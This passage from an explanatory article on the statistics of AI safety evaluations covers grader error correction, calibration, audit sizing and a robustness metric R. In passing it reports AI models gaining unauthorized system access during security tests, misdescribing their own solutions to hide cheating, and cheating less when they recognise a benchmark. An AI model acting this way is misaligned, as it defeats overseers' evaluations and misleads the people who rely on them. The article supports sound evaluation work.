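An evaluator can instead correct the unsafe rate for the grader's errors and apply the rule to the corrected rate. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate of successful attacks by the grader's precision, which removes the false alarms, but notes that this does not fix low recall. To account for missed unsafe responses as well, the evaluator must also divide by recall. For Qwen2.5-3B, multiplying two flagged responses by a precision of 0.889 gives 1.8 unsafe responses, and dividing that by a recall of 0.059 gives 30.

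Precision changes with the share of responses that are unsafe, so a correction for a new set of responses should use *specificity*, the share of harmless responses that the grader labels safe. Epidemiologists have long corrected disease surveys this way, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders. If *f* is the share of responses flagged and *s* is the specificity, the corrected unsafe rate is

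θ = (*f* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms, and the denominator scales up the remainder to allow for misses. With two flags in 1,000, a recall of 0.65 and no false alarms, θ is 0.31%. But a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would account for both flags and reduce θ to zero.

Recall and specificity are themselves estimates, from a *calibration set* of responses that people have also labelled. If the set has *m*₁ unsafe and *m*₀ harmless responses, the 95% interval is approximately

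θ ± 1.96 × √*V* / (*r* + *s* − 1), where

*V* = *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + θ² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁.

The three terms represent uncertainty about the flagged share, the specificity and the recall. Lee and colleagues first add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more accurate in small samples. They also shift its centre slightly and cut it off at 0 and 1. In their simulations, the corrected interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while the uncorrected one came close to 95% at only a few values of the true rate.

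Suppose people have labelled 100 unsafe and 500 harmless responses from the model in the example, and the grader flagged 65 of the unsafe ones and none of the harmless ones. The corrected 95% interval runs from 0 to about 1.15%. The pass/fail rule uses a one-sided bound, which the correction raises from 0.63% to about 0.90%. The model still passes, but a third flag would raise the bound to about 1.1% and make it fail, so R is 1 after the correction.

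Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, get a similar result by changing the limit and leaving the observed rate alone. If the acceptable unsafe rate is α, a model exactly at the limit will have a flagged share of

α′ = (1 − *s*) + (*r* + *s* − 1) × α.

With no false alarms and a recall of 0.65, a 1% limit becomes 0.65%. A run of 1,000 items can then pass with at most two flags, so R is again 1. With a recall of 0.06, the limit becomes 0.06%. A model at that limit would get no flags about 55% of the time, so even a run with no flags could not pass. Feng and colleagues then lower the threshold further to allow for uncertainty about recall and specificity. They prove that this keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model near the chosen level, such as 5%, when the samples are large.

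Both methods rely on normal approximations, which are weakest when failures are rare. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest exact bounds as future work. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, far above the limits that matter for severe harms. In the example, their formula would give a grader with no false alarms among 500 harmless responses a false-alarm rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. An exact calculation would allow a rate of up to 0.6%.

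### Are human labels better spent on the test itself?

An evaluator who can pay people to label a calibration set could instead have them label a random sample of the test responses and ignore the grader. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate varies less than an estimate from the same number of human labels, assuming that grader labels cost nothing. Under their formula, the correction may not help when the limit is low. If a grader is right 95% of the time on both unsafe and harmless responses, the correction helps only when the true unsafe rate is between about 6% and 94%. If it is right 99% of the time, the rate must still be above about 1%.

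False alarms are the main problem, because nearly all the responses are harmless. With no false alarms, the same formula favours the correction at a 1% unsafe rate once recall is just above one half. But showing that a grader's false-alarm rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 harmless responses graded without a mistake.

Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model graders on Chatbot Arena votes, and all were too inaccurate for the correction to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, they found GPT-4.1-mini accurate enough. For a behaviour test near a 1% limit, human labels on the test responses will often be the better use of money.

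Recall is also hard to measure when the model rarely gives unsafe responses, because the evaluator has few on which to test the grader. The example has two known unsafe responses, both known only because the grader caught them. The evaluator could obtain 100 by attacking the model or removing its safeguards, but the correction would then assume that the grader recognizes these as reliably as the unsafe responses in the test. Lee and colleagues warn that differences in length, style or type of prompt could make this assumption false.

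### Weak graders and borrowed calibration

The denominator of the correction, *r* + *s* − 1, is called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a small J is dangerous because dividing by it magnifies every error in the flagged share. For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's test, J was about 0.05, so one extra flag per 1,000 responses would raise the corrected unsafe rate by almost two percentage points.

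A small J can distort the results more when an evaluator compares two models but measures the grader's errors on only one of them. This saves half the labelling, and a developer might well do it when a new model arrives and labels for the old one already exist.

Fiedler tested this with multiple-choice questions, whose correct answers are known. A grader read a model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right choice. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5. The grader, Mistral Large, was far worse at judging Gemma's reasoning (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

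| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

When two models share a calibration set, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. In a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the raw difference wrongly made the more capable model look safer. Dividing it by a J of 0.38 would have nearly tripled it, to 33 points, with an interval far from zero.

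Separate calibration avoided the confident mistake, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels and uses the grader's labels only to refine it, so it depends less on a weak grader. It estimated the direction of the difference correctly, but its interval did not contain the true difference.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a good reason to reject shared calibration, but shared calibration can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

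### How much of the test must an audit cover?

Auditing the actual labels avoids assuming that error rates measured on a calibration set also apply to the evaluation. In the example, 998 responses are labelled "safe", and the pass is wrong if at least three of those labels are wrong. Suppose exactly three are wrong and a reviewer re-grades a random sample. The reviewer must re-grade 630 responses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, and about 980 to have a 95% chance of finding all three and so showing that the pass is wrong. A reviewer who notices only 80% of unsafe responses must re-grade about 790 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

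With an audit that large, the evaluator might as well re-grade all 998 items. The audit has to be so large because the share to be checked depends on R and hardly at all on the size of the test. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when R labels are wrong, the evaluator must check a share of about 1 − 0.05^(1/R).

| R | Share of the "safe" labels to re-grade |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
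| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |

Perhaps the most practical use of R is to decide how large an audit the verdict needs. A small random check adds little confidence in a verdict with a low R. With Phi-3.5-mini as the grader, re-grading 100 random "safe" responses and finding no errors would lower the chance of three or more misses from 24% to 19%. Re-grading 630 and finding none would lower it to about 2%.

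### Re-grading the suspicious responses

Many of the responses re-graded at random are plain refusals, which graders rarely get wrong. An evaluator can instead re-grade responses that look suspicious, such as those on which a second grader disagrees. If each missed response had an independent 80% chance of being among the 100 most suspicious, re-grading those 100 would find at least one of three misses 99% of the time.

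However, an evaluator who finds nothing among the suspicious responses learns little about the others without knowing how well the search works. Anthropic ran into this problem when it searched for cases where its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search by AI agents of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the company later found a fourth incident there. A broader scan then covered about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a preliminary scan had flagged, and the company found no further incidents as serious.

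Choosing which labels to re-grade can also bias the verdict. Re-grading only the responses labelled "safe" can only raise the number of unsafe responses. Re-grading only the flagged ones can only lower it, so a developer who hopes for a pass has a reason to check those more closely.

The same bias can affect a recall estimate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how often its automated monitor missed cheating by testing it on examples that people had found. Examples that people notice are probably easier for the monitor to catch than those they overlook, so recall measured this way may be too high. AISI told readers to treat its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

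Combining targeted and random re-grading works better than either alone. Suppose a reviewer checks the 100 most suspicious "safe" responses and finds two that are unsafe, then checks a random 100 of the remaining 898 and finds none. The number of unsafe responses rises to four, so the model still passes, but R falls to 1. If one unsafe response remained among the 898, the random check had only an 11% chance of finding it. The evaluator should report the two checks separately, because pooling them as "two errors in 200" would suggest an error rate of 1%, or about ten wrong labels in the whole set.

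A grader can also choose which items go to human review. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language-model grader labels a response only when a measure of its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise it searches the web, and if the uncertainty remains high, the response goes to a person. A calibration set determines the cut-off so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the labels the grader gives stays below a chosen level.

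For a small R, that level would have to be very low. In the example, an error rate of 1% would allow about ten wrong labels, and three are enough to overturn the result. Keeping the expected number below three requires an error rate under 0.3%. Demonstrating a rate that low takes about 1,000 calibration items with no errors, which is as many items as the test contains.

Human reviewers can also introduce errors. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming through attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed to be at fault, judging by the model's own account, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions and the labels were right. A hurried audit that relied on the model's account would have removed correct flags.

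### What to put in the report

An evaluator can use nine lines to report the information readers need for these calculations. For the example, with an audit added, the lines might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Pass if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate is at most 1% |
| Items (*n*) | 1,000 prompts, one response each |
| Unsafe labels (*k*) | 2 |
| R | 3 |
| Unit and direction | Responses, from "safe" to "unsafe" |
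| Recall on this model's responses | 65 of 100 known unsafe responses, obtained by attacking the model (95% interval 55% to 74%) |
| Precision on this model's responses | 2 of 2 flags correct; no false alarms among 500 other harmless responses |
| Missing labels | None |
| Audit | A person re-graded 630 of the 998 "safe" responses, chosen at random, and changed none |

The recall line gives the source of the unsafe responses because attacks may produce answers that are easier or harder to recognize than those in the test. The precision line includes the harmless responses because two correct flags are very weak evidence. Missing labels need their own line because three of them, if all unsafe, would overturn this pass.

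A reader can calculate from these entries that the chance of three or more misses was about 24% before the audit and, if the reviewer overlooked nothing, is about 2% after it. If the audit had found one unsafe response, the evaluator would have had to change *k* to 3 and R to 2 and report the change.

The same form works for a test of dangerous capabilities, with "solved" in place of "unsafe". Recall is then the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts. For a comparison of two models, the evaluator should replace *n* and *k* with the four paired counts and give recall and precision for each model separately. Fiedler's checklist for language-model graders shares some items with this form. Fiedler also asks evaluators to state whether they corrected the scores, whether the models shared a calibration set, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include.

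### Objections to reporting R

For a single model and a fixed threshold, R adds no information, because anyone who knows the rule, *n* and *k* can calculate it. The trial index similarly adds little to a p-value and the number of events. Printing R is still convenient, because a reader can compare it directly with the number of errors an audit found and can see from it how large the audit should have been. If space is short, the rule, *n*, *k* and the recall are more important than R. When two models are compared, R does add information, because nobody can calculate it from the two scores alone.

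Developers could also inflate R by adding easy items. If the evaluator in the example added 1,000 prompts that every model refuses, the rule would allow 12 unsafe labels and R would rise from 3 to 11, even though the model would be no safer and the original labels no more accurate. The grader's overall error rate would also fall, because the extra refusals would be easy to grade. Fixing the set of prompts before testing prevents this. Reporting R for each category reveals the inflation, because the easy prompts would not raise R for the categories that contain the hard ones.

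A more serious worry is that readers will adopt another arbitrary cut-off, such as an R of "at least 5". Alexander and colleagues note that researchers often treat the trial index this way. No single cut-off would make sense, because the R needed depends on the grader's recall. With two flags and the assumptions used above, keeping the chance of a reversal below 5% requires an R of 2 for the HarmBench classifier, 6 for Phi-3.5-mini and about 100 for Qwen2.5-3B. The 5% limit is also arbitrary, but it at least describes how likely the verdict is to be wrong.

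R also doesn't account for kinds of requests missing from the prompts. Suppose the 1,000 prompts omit a kind of request that makes up 2% of real use, and the model always answers it unsafely. The true unsafe rate is then above 2%, which is twice the limit, but R is still 3 and a perfect audit would find nothing wrong.

The model's behaviour may also change when it recognizes a test. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat and measured how often it cheated. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark lowered the rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. If a test of 100 attempts allowed at most ten cases of cheating, Fable 5.2 would pass with an R of 4 when told about the benchmark and fail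 by 24 labels when not told.

Developers have begun to measure this awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from the institute's own testing that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

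Re-grading cannot correct for a model recognizing the test, because a response that is safe only for that reason is still correctly labelled "safe". To find out how much the verdict depends on this, the evaluator has to rerun the test with different cues and report both results.
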